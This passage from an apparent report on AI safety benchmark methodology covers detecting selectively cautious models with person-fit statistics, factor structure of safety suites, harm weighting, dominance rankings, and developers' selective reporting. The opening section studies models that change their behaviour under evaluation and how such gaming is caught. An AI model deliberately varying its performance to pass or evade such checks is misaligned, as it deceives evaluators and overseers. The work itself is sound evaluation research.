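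Person-fit flagged 80 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the model was selectively cautious, depending on how the instruction was worded and when it applied, but only 35 per cent of those in which it was cautious throughout. This is a limit of the method itself, because a model that becomes equally careful on everything answers as a safer model would, and its pattern of answers is not unusual. The number of runs was also small. For caution aimed at one category of harm, person-fit flagged 28 of 31 runs, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 75 to 97 per cent.

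Uniform caution is easier to catch with an earlier measurement. Such caution raised the estimated ability by 1.69 units in the median run, and comparing a 40-item test with the model's previous result flagged 84 per cent of these runs. Person-fit and this comparison together caught 94 to 97 per cent of runs of every kind. The comparison depends on the earlier result being typical of the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that was equally cautious both times would show no shift.

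The same data can show whether an online service still provides the model it claims to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items from each of 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by matching the answers with stored ones. This works because even models with nearly equal abilities on all the benchmarks differed on hundreds of individual items.

A flag from any of these checks is a reason to look closer, but many flags will be false alarms. If 5 of 100 models behaved selectively, a test with a 10 per cent false-positive rate would flag most of those five along with nine or ten ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be ordinary. Judge errors, a different mix of training languages or a safety method that works on some harms and not others could also produce an odd pattern. All the cautious models in the experiment were following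 a written instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

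## Several kinds of safety in one number

Averaging the tasks in a suite is easiest to justify if they all measure roughly the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this for their eight benchmarks, using the two-parameter model's estimate of each AI model's ability on each task. A single number explained less than half of the differences between AI models.

### How many things a suite measures

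Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. It treats a model's score on each task as a weighted sum:

score = l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + … + remainder

F₁ and F₂ are the model's positions on the factors. The weights l₁ and l₂ are the task's loadings, which measure how strongly the task reflects each factor. With standardised scores and only one factor, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If many observed correlations are far from these products, one factor is not enough to explain them.

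The analysis covered the 134 models that had a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in their abilities and fitted badly, with an error measure of 0.32 where 0.06 or less counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent. The three factors group the tasks like this:

| Factor | Tasks | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models |
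| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text-scoring model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | phrase search |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89, so the two tests are nearly duplicates. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

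Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three. One version of a standard test retained three factors and another retained two. When they fitted the individual answers directly, two factors gave the better BIC, although a third still improved predictions for models left out of the fit. They regard "at least two" as the firm result and their factor names as summaries of which tasks go together.

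Another reason for caution is that each group of tasks has its own kind of judge, as the last column of the table shows. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. How a benchmark was scored was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it resembled. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests judged by a language model. Scoring by phrase search might therefore explain part of the link between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The opposition between refusal and over-refusal is better supported, since Desai and colleagues found it too.

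They also found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often correlate weakly, and sometimes not at all or negatively, particularly on refusal and bias. Capability tests come closer to measuring one thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in ten capability benchmarks, and an earlier study described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found 65.6 per cent. These studies used different models and different numbers of tasks, so the comparison with 47 per cent is rough.

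Combining the tasks can still make sense. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health. Doctors add up the signs because each one matters, so the signs don't need to correlate. A safety score can work the same way, but then its weights have to come from a judgement about what matters, because there is no common ability for the tasks to measure.

### Counting one behaviour twice

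Suppose a suite has two near-duplicate sets of harmful requests, a truthfulness task and a set of harmless requests. A developer makes a model more cautious about everything:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 80 | 95 |
| Truthfulness | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless requests answered | 90 | 70 |
| Mean of the four tasks | 80.0 | 82.5 |
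| Mean with sets 1 and 2 merged | 80.0 | 78.3 |

The model gained 15 points on harmful requests and lost 20 on harmless ones. The plain mean rises only because it counts the gain twice. A program that refused every request would be useless, but it would average at least 62.5 per cent on the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, because five of them reward refusing harmful requests.

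Near-duplicate tasks also distort rankings. In the invented suite of five tasks, B beats A on tasks 1 to 3. If those three were near-duplicates and counted as one task, B would win only one task of three and lose its lead in mean rank.

A badly chosen formula can reward blanket caution even within one task. In R-Judge, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" labels that were correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated this as 0.690 for R-Judge, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the harmless records but scored only slightly higher, at 0.702.

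Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, gives a score of 0.5 to a model that always gives the same answer. Averaging the two kinds of request equally also corrects the score of the cautious model above, which falls from 85 to 82.5. But a low false-alarm rate can also mislead. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a moderation model with few false alarms let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hateful but contains no slur.

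Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score so that refusals raise it, as they do on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items then had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by the three-task average, up from 0.79. The reversed average is easier to measure because all three tasks now reflect strictness, but it would be a poor target for developers because it rewards refusing harmless requests. The researchers recommend reporting distinct abilities separately, justifying the weights of any average, and checking whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones.

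### Safety scores and general capability

A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it reads the questions better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the single weighted combination that varied most between models. Then they correlated each model's position on it with its safety scores, after turning every safety score so that higher was safer:

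| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. This lets developers present an ordinary capability gain as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

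Their models are long out of date, but newer work finds some of the same patterns. Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. An unbiased answer to a BBQ question often requires noticing that the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. BBQ accuracy makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety mean. Desai and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between capability and scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

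In other studies, the link between safety and general ability is weak or depends on the measure, the models included or the analysis. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined AI agents are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models resisted attacks better in languages in which they scored higher on exam questions, but the correlation shrank from −0.47 to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlates at 0.71 with MMLU exam scores, while the share of harmless records that models recognise correlates at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models.

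Small pools of models often produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and refraining from harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They calculated that a quarter of all seven-model samples from the 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

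Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it also labelled 96 per cent of harmless records as unsafe, and it was the second worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it was given. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it isn't capable enough to complete the task.

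For a particular harm, a buyer may reasonably not care why a model is safer, since users benefit from fewer biased answers even if the improvement comes from better reasoning. But capability can also make the remaining failures worse. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, which could not have produced a usable weapon design even if it had complied with every request. Two models that each comply with 2 per cent of dangerous requests are not equally safe if only one gives instructions that work. An average can also hide opposite trends. The average score on a suite containing both ETHICS and WMDP might not change as models gained both moral knowledge and knowledge useful for weapons.

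### Who sets the harm weights

Of the few safety benchmarks that grade severity, Yu and colleagues found that most relied on the researchers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason for their grades at all. Several recent benchmarks use numerical weights, which they obtained in very different ways:

- *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1.
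- *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights severe, moderate and mild harms 24:8:1. Its makers searched for the weights that kept the ranking of models most stable.
- *MME-Safety* (2026) has GPT-4o rate each request from 0 to 10, with 1 to 3 for minor harm and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm.
- *CAPSafe* (2026), a test for robots and other physical agents, averages ratings from two language models on a scale from 1 to 10.

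These choices can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose tasks 1 to 3 of the invented suite test severe harms and tasks 4 and 5 test mild ones. A leads B by 3.4 points with weights of 3 and 1, but B leads by 0.4 with weights of 24 and 1. If tasks 4 and 5 tested moderate harms instead, the second scheme would give weights of 24 and 8, the same 3:1 ratio as in the first scheme, and A would lead again.

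Choosing weights that make the ranking stable is statistically appealing, but it provides no evidence about how much worse a severe harm is than a milder one. The most stable weights might just emphasize the tasks with the least noise.

Language models' severity ratings are consistent with one another, and people seem to agree with their order. The ratings from the two models that *CAPSafe* used had a rank correlation of 0.94, and people agreed with the order of severity in 28 of 30 pairs of hazards. However, some pairs were easy because the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels. The comparison also tested only which hazard was worse, while a weighted mean depends on how many times worse it is. When ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 are added up, ten minor harms rated 1 count the same as a catastrophe rated 10. Few people would accept that, but a scale that stops at 10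 can't give the catastrophe any more weight relative to those harms.

*SciHazard* (2026) multiplies instead of averaging, so that the harm of an answer depends on the request and the response together:

harm = H × R × (E + N)/8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E rates how usable the instructions are, and N rates how much they add to what the user could already find, each from 1 to 4. A fully detailed answer to a request of severity 5 scores 5, while a vague and unoriginal one scores 1.25. Pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish these two answers. The vague answer still scores higher than a fully detailed answer to a request of severity 1, which scores 1. This ordering is a value judgement built into the formula.

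Severity also depends on what people use the model for. *HALF* would move translation to its severe category if the text were an asylum application or a patient's consent form, and would move a chatbot there if it offered mental health support. One published set of weights therefore can't suit every buyer. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to state whose values their harm judgements reflect, such as those of experts, lawmakers or affected communities, and to treat systematic disagreement between groups as information instead of averaging it away.

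### Minimum scores and worst tasks

A minimum score prevents strength on one task from making up for weakness on another. Engineers use a similar idea in Safety Integrity Levels, which set a target for the probability of a dangerous failure. Yu and colleagues suggest these as a model for AI. They also suggest safety margins, which would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the failure rate in real use.

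Minimum scores avoid the need for weights, but someone still has to choose the minimums. Requiring 85 per cent on every task of the invented suite would reject B and keep A and C. Requiring 94 per cent on tasks 1 to 3, with no minimum elsewhere, would reject A and C and keep B.

A fixed minimum for each task also becomes harder to meet as a suite adds tasks. A model with a true safe-response rate of 92 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of scoring below 90 on a task of 200 items. If twelve such tasks each had a minimum of 90, the model would fail at least one about 79 per cent of the time. Testers who worry more about passing unsafe models than failing acceptable ones could require the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the minimum, as in a non-inferiority test, but that needs long tests. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items with no failures, by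 the rule of three.

Ranking models by their worst task uses the same principle without a threshold, but the worst score is biased downwards because the lowest of several scores is likely to be low partly by chance. If a model is safe 90 per cent of the time on each of ten tasks, its worst score will average about 80 per cent with 25 items per task and about 88.5 per cent with 1,000. Worst-task scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same suite, and even then a single short task can determine them. In the HELM Safety results for six models, HarmBench was the worst task for five, so ranking by the worst task would almost ignore the other four tasks.

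### Tail measures and dominance

A less fragile measure averages the worst part of the results instead of taking the single worst. Tail value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst share p of outcomes. For the five tasks of the invented suite, it gives:

| Worst tasks included | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 80.3 |
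| 5 | 92.0 | 83.4 |

A is ahead in every row, which is called second-order stochastic dominance. It means that anyone who dislikes risk should prefer A, however strongly they dislike it. First-order dominance is stricter, because A would have to be ahead at every position when each model's scores are sorted from worst to best. A's sorted scores are 88, 90, 93, 94 and 95, while B's are 60, 72, 94, 95 and 96. A is ahead on the first two and B on the last three, so neither model has first-order dominance over the other.

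The second-order result chooses between A and B without weights by sorting the scores and ignoring which task each came from. This is valid only if a point is worth the same on a weapons task as on a task about insulting jokes. If the models are instead compared task by task, A dominates C because it scores higher on all five tasks, so any sensible set of weights ranks A above C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Some weights favour A and others favour B, so ranking them requires a value judgement about how much each task matters.

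An analyst can decline to make that judgement. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) proposes reporting the set of options that no other option dominates, which for the invented suite would be A and B. This set can become too large to be useful. If two models were evenly matched and their results on twelve tasks were independent, one of them would win all twelve only about once in 2,000 comparisons. Noise also enlarges the set. If testers drew 200 new items for each task, C would beat A on at least one task about 86 per cent of the time, and A would no longer appear to dominate C.

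Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, produce a full ranking from dominance by applying it to individual answers. They first convert each metric to a percentile among all the models' answers, then combine the metrics into one score per answer with a weighted geometric mean. To compare models i and j, let T(p) be p times the tail value at risk. The violation ratio is

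ε(i, j) = ∫ max(Tⱼ(p) − Tᵢ(p), 0)² dp / ∫ (Tᵢ(p) − Tⱼ(p))² dp

The ratio is 0 if model i dominates model j, 1 if j dominates i, and in between if their curves cross. The method averages each model's ratios over all its rivals and ranks the model with the lowest average first. To test the differences between models, Nitsure and colleagues estimate the variability of those differences from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, apply a Bonferroni correction across all pairs, and combine the pairwise results with a Borda count. The percentiles, the averaging over rivals, the correction and the Borda count all depend on which other models are included, so the method has the same problems with weak or cloned models as mean ranks do.

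Its results show that a win rate can miss how bad a model's worst answers are. On 5,000 instructions answered by 12 models, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last under the dominance methods, because its bad answers were very bad. The second-order ranking also agreed fairly well with one based on ChatGPT's ratings, although those ratings are only a stand-in for human opinion.

The toxicity experiment is closer to a safety test. Nitsure and colleagues collected about 200,000 completions from each of five open models and scored them on six measures of toxicity. MPT 30B ranked first and Llama 2 70B last, and first- and second-order dominance gave the same order. But Falcon 40B ranked fourth when the software scored only the model's words, and second when it scored them together with the prompt. For these five old models, the choice of text to score affected the ranking more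 than attention to the tail did.

The method is also useful only when answers are scored by degree. If every answer is either safe or unsafe, both kinds of dominance just compare the two models' rates of safe answers, so the method adds nothing to the pass-or-fail scores that most safety benchmarks use. Even with graded scores, merging the metrics first can hide how they are related, such as whether a model's insults and threats appear in the same answers. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that compares all the metrics jointly and preserves these relationships.

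Simpler scores subtract a penalty for risk from the mean, but the usual penalty, the standard deviation, can lower a model's score when it does better on one task. A model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 100 on four tasks is at least as good as one that scores 90 on all four, yet its mean minus its standard deviation is 88.2, compared with 90 for the other. Nitsure and colleagues list penalties without this flaw, including the average shortfall below the mean, which gives the first model a score of 90.6.

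### One number or a profile

The best argument for one number is that buyers have to choose a model, and a company given a dozen separate scores will combine them anyway, probably without writing down the weights. If the formula is published, others can at least criticize it. One number also makes it easier for the public to compare models, which puts pressure on developers who rank badly, and it can show a trend over several years if the tasks, judges and weights stay fixed.

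The pressure a single score puts on developers is also the best argument against it. They will raise the score in whatever way is easiest, and in a suite with many refusal tasks and few harmless requests, that may mean making the model refuse more requests of every kind. A profile, with separate scores for each kind of safety, would reveal this change immediately. It would also let a hospital and a games company apply their own priorities to the same results, and show whether a rise in the combined score came from fewer dangerous answers or only from better reasoning on bias questions.

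Each score in a profile rests on fewer test items than a single combined score, so it is noisier, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. Too many scores would bring back the table that the summary was meant to replace. Three or four, one for each group of tasks with similar patterns of results, would avoid most of these problems, as long as more serious harms grouped with minor ones have their own minimum scores.

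A publisher who still wants a headline ranking can state how much it depends on the weights. For the invented suite, printing the ratio of weights at which B overtakes A, about 15 to 1, would be enough. Readers who know what the tasks contain can then decide whether the ratio they would choose is above or below that.

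## Choosing tasks after seeing the results

Readers can recalculate a published average with different weights, but only for the tasks that the publisher included. Suppose B's developer runs the whole invented suite and publishes only tasks 1 to 3. B beats A on every published task, with a mean of 95 to A's 94. All the published numbers are true, but readers cannot use them to calculate how badly B lost to A on the other two tasks.

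Significance tests do not correct for selective reporting, because a p-value is valid only if someone chose the tasks before seeing the results. Six wins out of six have a p-value of 0.03, since one of two equally safe models would win all six tasks only 3 per cent of the time. But a developer who runs 20 tasks can report six wins out of six whenever its model wins at least six of the 20. A model that is as safe as its rival does that about 98 per cent of the time.

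The usual corrections for multiple comparisons fail when tasks are chosen after seeing the results. Bonferroni's significance threshold depends on the number of comparisons, and the reader sees only one. Correcting for the choice of tasks would mean counting all 38,760 ways to pick six tasks from 20, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0000013. Six tasks can't produce a p-value that low, so no selected result would count as significant, even if the difference was real. A reader who knew about the other 14 tasks would do better to ask for their results.

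### Twenty wins out of twenty

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed that a bad idea can look good. They maintain a collection of labelled time series that researchers have used since 2002 to test classification methods. The simplest method compares each new series with the known ones point by point and gives it the label of the most similar one.

They wrote an extract from an imaginary paper that proposed a new measure of similarity called First Quarter Truncation (FQT), which only deletes the first quarter of every series before applying the standard measure. In the extract, FQT had a lower error rate than the standard measure on all 20 datasets tested, by 2.7 percentage points on average and 6.8 points in the best case.

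The archive then had 85 datasets. If only gains of at least one point count as wins, FQT won on 19 of them and lost or drew on the other 66. (One of the 20 advertised wins was by 0.8 points.) The losses were generally larger than the wins, and FQT raised the error rate by 23 points on one set of medical images.

The sign test gives 20 wins out of 20 a p-value of 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002. The Wilcoxon test gives the same value because every difference has the same sign. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 26,000 comparisons. Resampling the 20 datasets would not reveal the problem either, since every resample would contain 20 wins.

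Collecting more data for the same 20 datasets might not expose the error, which is to assume that the other datasets are similar. The opening of some series may really be useless, in which case FQT would keep winning on them. Similarly, B's one-point leads on tasks 1 to 3 could be real, in which case thousands of new prompts for those tasks would only confirm them.

Dau and colleagues quote published papers that used only part of the archive without explaining why, including one that tested 48 of the 85 datasets. They say that an outsider cannot tell a fair selection from a biased one, though they do not accuse anyone of cheating. They accept some reasons for testing a subset. For example, one team used 17 datasets with few cases because its method was slow, and readers can check that reason. Lack of space is a poor excuse, since a single chart can summarise any number of datasets.

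### How many methods can be made to look best

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom the choice of datasets gives an author. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then searched for small selections that would make each method look good:

| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
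|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

With four datasets, six of the 13 methods (46 per cent) could be claimed as the best, and at least five of those claims would be wrong. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets. Going from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent.

The methods with the most erratic results gained the most from selective choice of datasets. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but an author who chose which ones to report could have presented it as the best method on as many as six. Roque and colleagues calculated what an author could do this way, but did not measure how many authors do it.

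A small selection of tasks can mislead even when nobody cheats. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that changing the tasks could significantly alter how algorithms compare, and they argue that a method can succeed because of the tasks its field happens to favour. Choosing tasks at random prevents deliberate selection, but the resulting ranking can still be badly wrong. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random subsets of tasks usually ranked agents reasonably well, but on one science-coding benchmark the correlation with the full ranking fell as low as −0.19. Choosing tasks of middling difficulty was more reliable, with a lowest correlation of 0.56.

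### How later forecasting benchmarks responded

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) cite Roque and colleagues as a reason for building a larger benchmark, *fev-bench*. It has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven areas, including energy, health and retail. Most datasets appear only once, because reusing one with a different forecasting period would create a closely related task that adds little information. A model that crashes or runs out of time on a task gets the score of a simple baseline forecast, so a developer cannot improve a model's average by letting the hardest tasks fail.

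The benchmark reports two aggregates. One is the mean win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. The other is a skill score, which compares a model's errors with those of the baseline:

S = 1 − (e₁/b₁ × e₂/b₂ × … × eₘ/bₘ)^(1/m)

Here e is the model's error on a task and b is the baseline's. Shchur and colleagues include the skill score to make up for the weaknesses of win rates described earlier. They also resample the tasks to get an interval for each pair of models, though resampling would not correct for a biased choice of the original 100 tasks.

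The skill score would suit safety tests in one respect, because it treats halving unsafe answers as equally important however many there were to begin with. With A as the baseline, the ratios of B's unsafe answers to A's on the five invented tasks are 5/6, 4/5, 6/7, 40/12 and 28/10. Their geometric mean is 1.40, so B gives about 40 per cent more unsafe answers than A by this measure, and its skill score is −0.40.

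However, a perfect score on one task could have a large effect on the average. The formula limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so a model with no unsafe answers on a task gets a ratio of 0.01. If the baseline has one unsafe answer in 100 on that task, a model that also has one gets a ratio of 1. In a suite of five tasks, eliminating that one unsafe answer would lower the model's average ratio by 60 per cent.

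Other forecasting benchmarks make similar choices. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) adopts both the skill score and the win rate. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids much-used datasets and builds 98 tasks from 50 fresh ones. The TIME leaderboard shows mean ranks beside error scores, and the two can rank different models first. In *Toto 2.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of forecasting models, the largest version has the best mean rank on one measure of error, but a much smaller version has the lowest error on that measure. So even when the tasks are fixed, a developer can still choose which aggregate to advertise.

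### What AI developers report

AI developers have many more safety tests to choose from than the forecasters had datasets. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The survey's later version, *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), lists 144 datasets. If two equally safe models were tested on all 144, each would win on about 72, and each developer could publish a favorable comparison by reporting only those.

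Röttger and colleagues also checked what safety results developers published with 29 leading models of mid-2024. Developers published none for 13 of the models. Of the other 16, 11 were tested on undisclosed data, including three that were tested on nothing else. Across all the models, developers used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once. They used the most popular, TruthfulQA, for eight models and often presented it as a test of capability.

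Reporting was still sparse for models released in late 2025. Stanford HAI looked for results on nine public tests of safety and responsible behaviour from the developers of seven prominent models, and most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine. Almost all the developers did report results on standard capability tests.

Stanford HAI points out that empty entries do not mean developers ignore safety, because developers run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a comparable form. Even when they describe their tests, they may leave out important details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It found that the developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

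None of this proves that developers choose tests based on the results. A developer might skip an old public test because every current model passes it. But a buyer cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test for that reason or because its model scored badly.

The HELM Safety scores given earlier for six models show how much the choice could matter. GPT-5 has the best mean over all five tasks. An advertiser who could pick any three tasks could make GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro look safest:

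| Tasks chosen | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.860 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ, Anthropic Red Team | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.977 |
| BBQ, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.983 |

Some of these leads are small enough to come from rounding, but an advertisement could omit that. Leaving out HarmBench is enough to hide Gemini's main weakness.

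### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also keep the tasks fixed and choose among versions of its own model. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by general quality. People vote between two anonymous answers, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

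*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard the paper studied.

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the model versions tested are equally good. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected excess is about 0.85 standard errors for the best of three versions, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.0 for the best of 27. Suppose the developer of model C tests ten versions on the invented suite, with 200 items per task. All ten are as safe as C, but they fail on different items. The standard error of the mean is about 0.9 points, so the best version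 would score about 92.4 on average, which is above A's true mean of 92 even though C's true mean is 91.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher score. LMArena also said that any developer could test several versions, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. However, Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs in the period they examined.

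The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a simulation, while its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52 per cent of votes.

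Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. In the simulation, the versions differ in quality as well as in luck, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. Bias from luck fades on a live leaderboard as new votes arrive, but a safety suite with fixed prompts gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays. A developer might also pick a version that is safer on the suite's prompts but no safer on other requests.

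Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts part of what the critics wanted. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. If voting began before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers can still withdraw unreleased versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

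### Fixed suites and registered plans

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is for an independent tester to run the same suite on every model and publish all the results. Kaiyom and colleagues did this with HELM Safety after finding that developers and benchmark makers had left gaps in the results for the 24 models. The tester has to pay for every run and needs access to the models, which developers may refuse. Smaller official subsets can reduce the cost. Shchur and colleagues offer a subset of 20 of their 100 tasks that gives roughly the same ranking as the full set, so developers have less excuse to choose their own.

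A fixed suite also becomes a target. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes how forecasting researchers competed for small improvements on the same few datasets, until doing well on the benchmark risked replacing good forecasting as the goal. Someone still has to choose the suite, and *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) notes that curated suites do not adapt when the available datasets or models change. Organisers should at least state what they left out, but Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks did so.

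A registered analysis plan allows more flexibility. Before testing, the developer or tester publishes a dated document that names the tasks, the model version, the judge, the pass mark, the aggregate and any significance tests. The plan should also specify how to handle missing results. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label any findings as unplanned and confirm them on new tasks.

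A promise alone is weak protection. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the UCR archive had to promise informally to test on all its datasets. Dau and colleagues report that some used only a subset anyway, and suspect that they avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice. A developer could also run the tests privately and then register a plan that suits the results. Registration is therefore much more convincing when an independent tester holds the test items and publishes the results whatever they are, as Arena does for public models.

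Registration costs little money but can delay reports of new dangers. If testers discover an attack halfway through an evaluation, they should report it immediately, even though it was not in the plan. They can keep it out of the planned comparison and test every model against it in the next round.

### Hidden items and published answers

Keeping the items secret makes it harder to train a model on the test or to choose a version that happens to pass it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as the share of Arena data in its training mix rose from zero to 70 per cent. LMArena objects that the gain may not carry over to live voting, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. Most safety suites also use fixed prompts and automatic judges,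 so this objection does little to rule out similar gains on them.

Keeping test items secret helps only if they are hidden from the developer. Developers who use their own undisclosed tests can choose both the items and which results to report, and nobody else can repeat the work. An independent tester avoids this, but readers then have to trust the tester. Kaiyom and colleagues complain that the UK's AI safety institute published results for five models without naming them, and that outsiders cannot confirm the findings of private evaluators who test models before release.

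Hidden items also leak, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the prompts there. Every private trial gives the developer another look at them. New public items are exposed even sooner. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing stops developers from training future models on the new datasets in TIME. They see no reliable way to detect this automatically, so public benchmarks have to rely on developers to report it.

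Testers therefore need to replace items regularly, which costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare. One solution is to run old and new items side by side for one round. Another is to generate variations at random. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a competition between methods of training neural networks. The competition combines a score across all its standard problems with tests on randomised versions, which stand in for new problems. To compare safety fairly, testers should give every model the same randomly generated variations.

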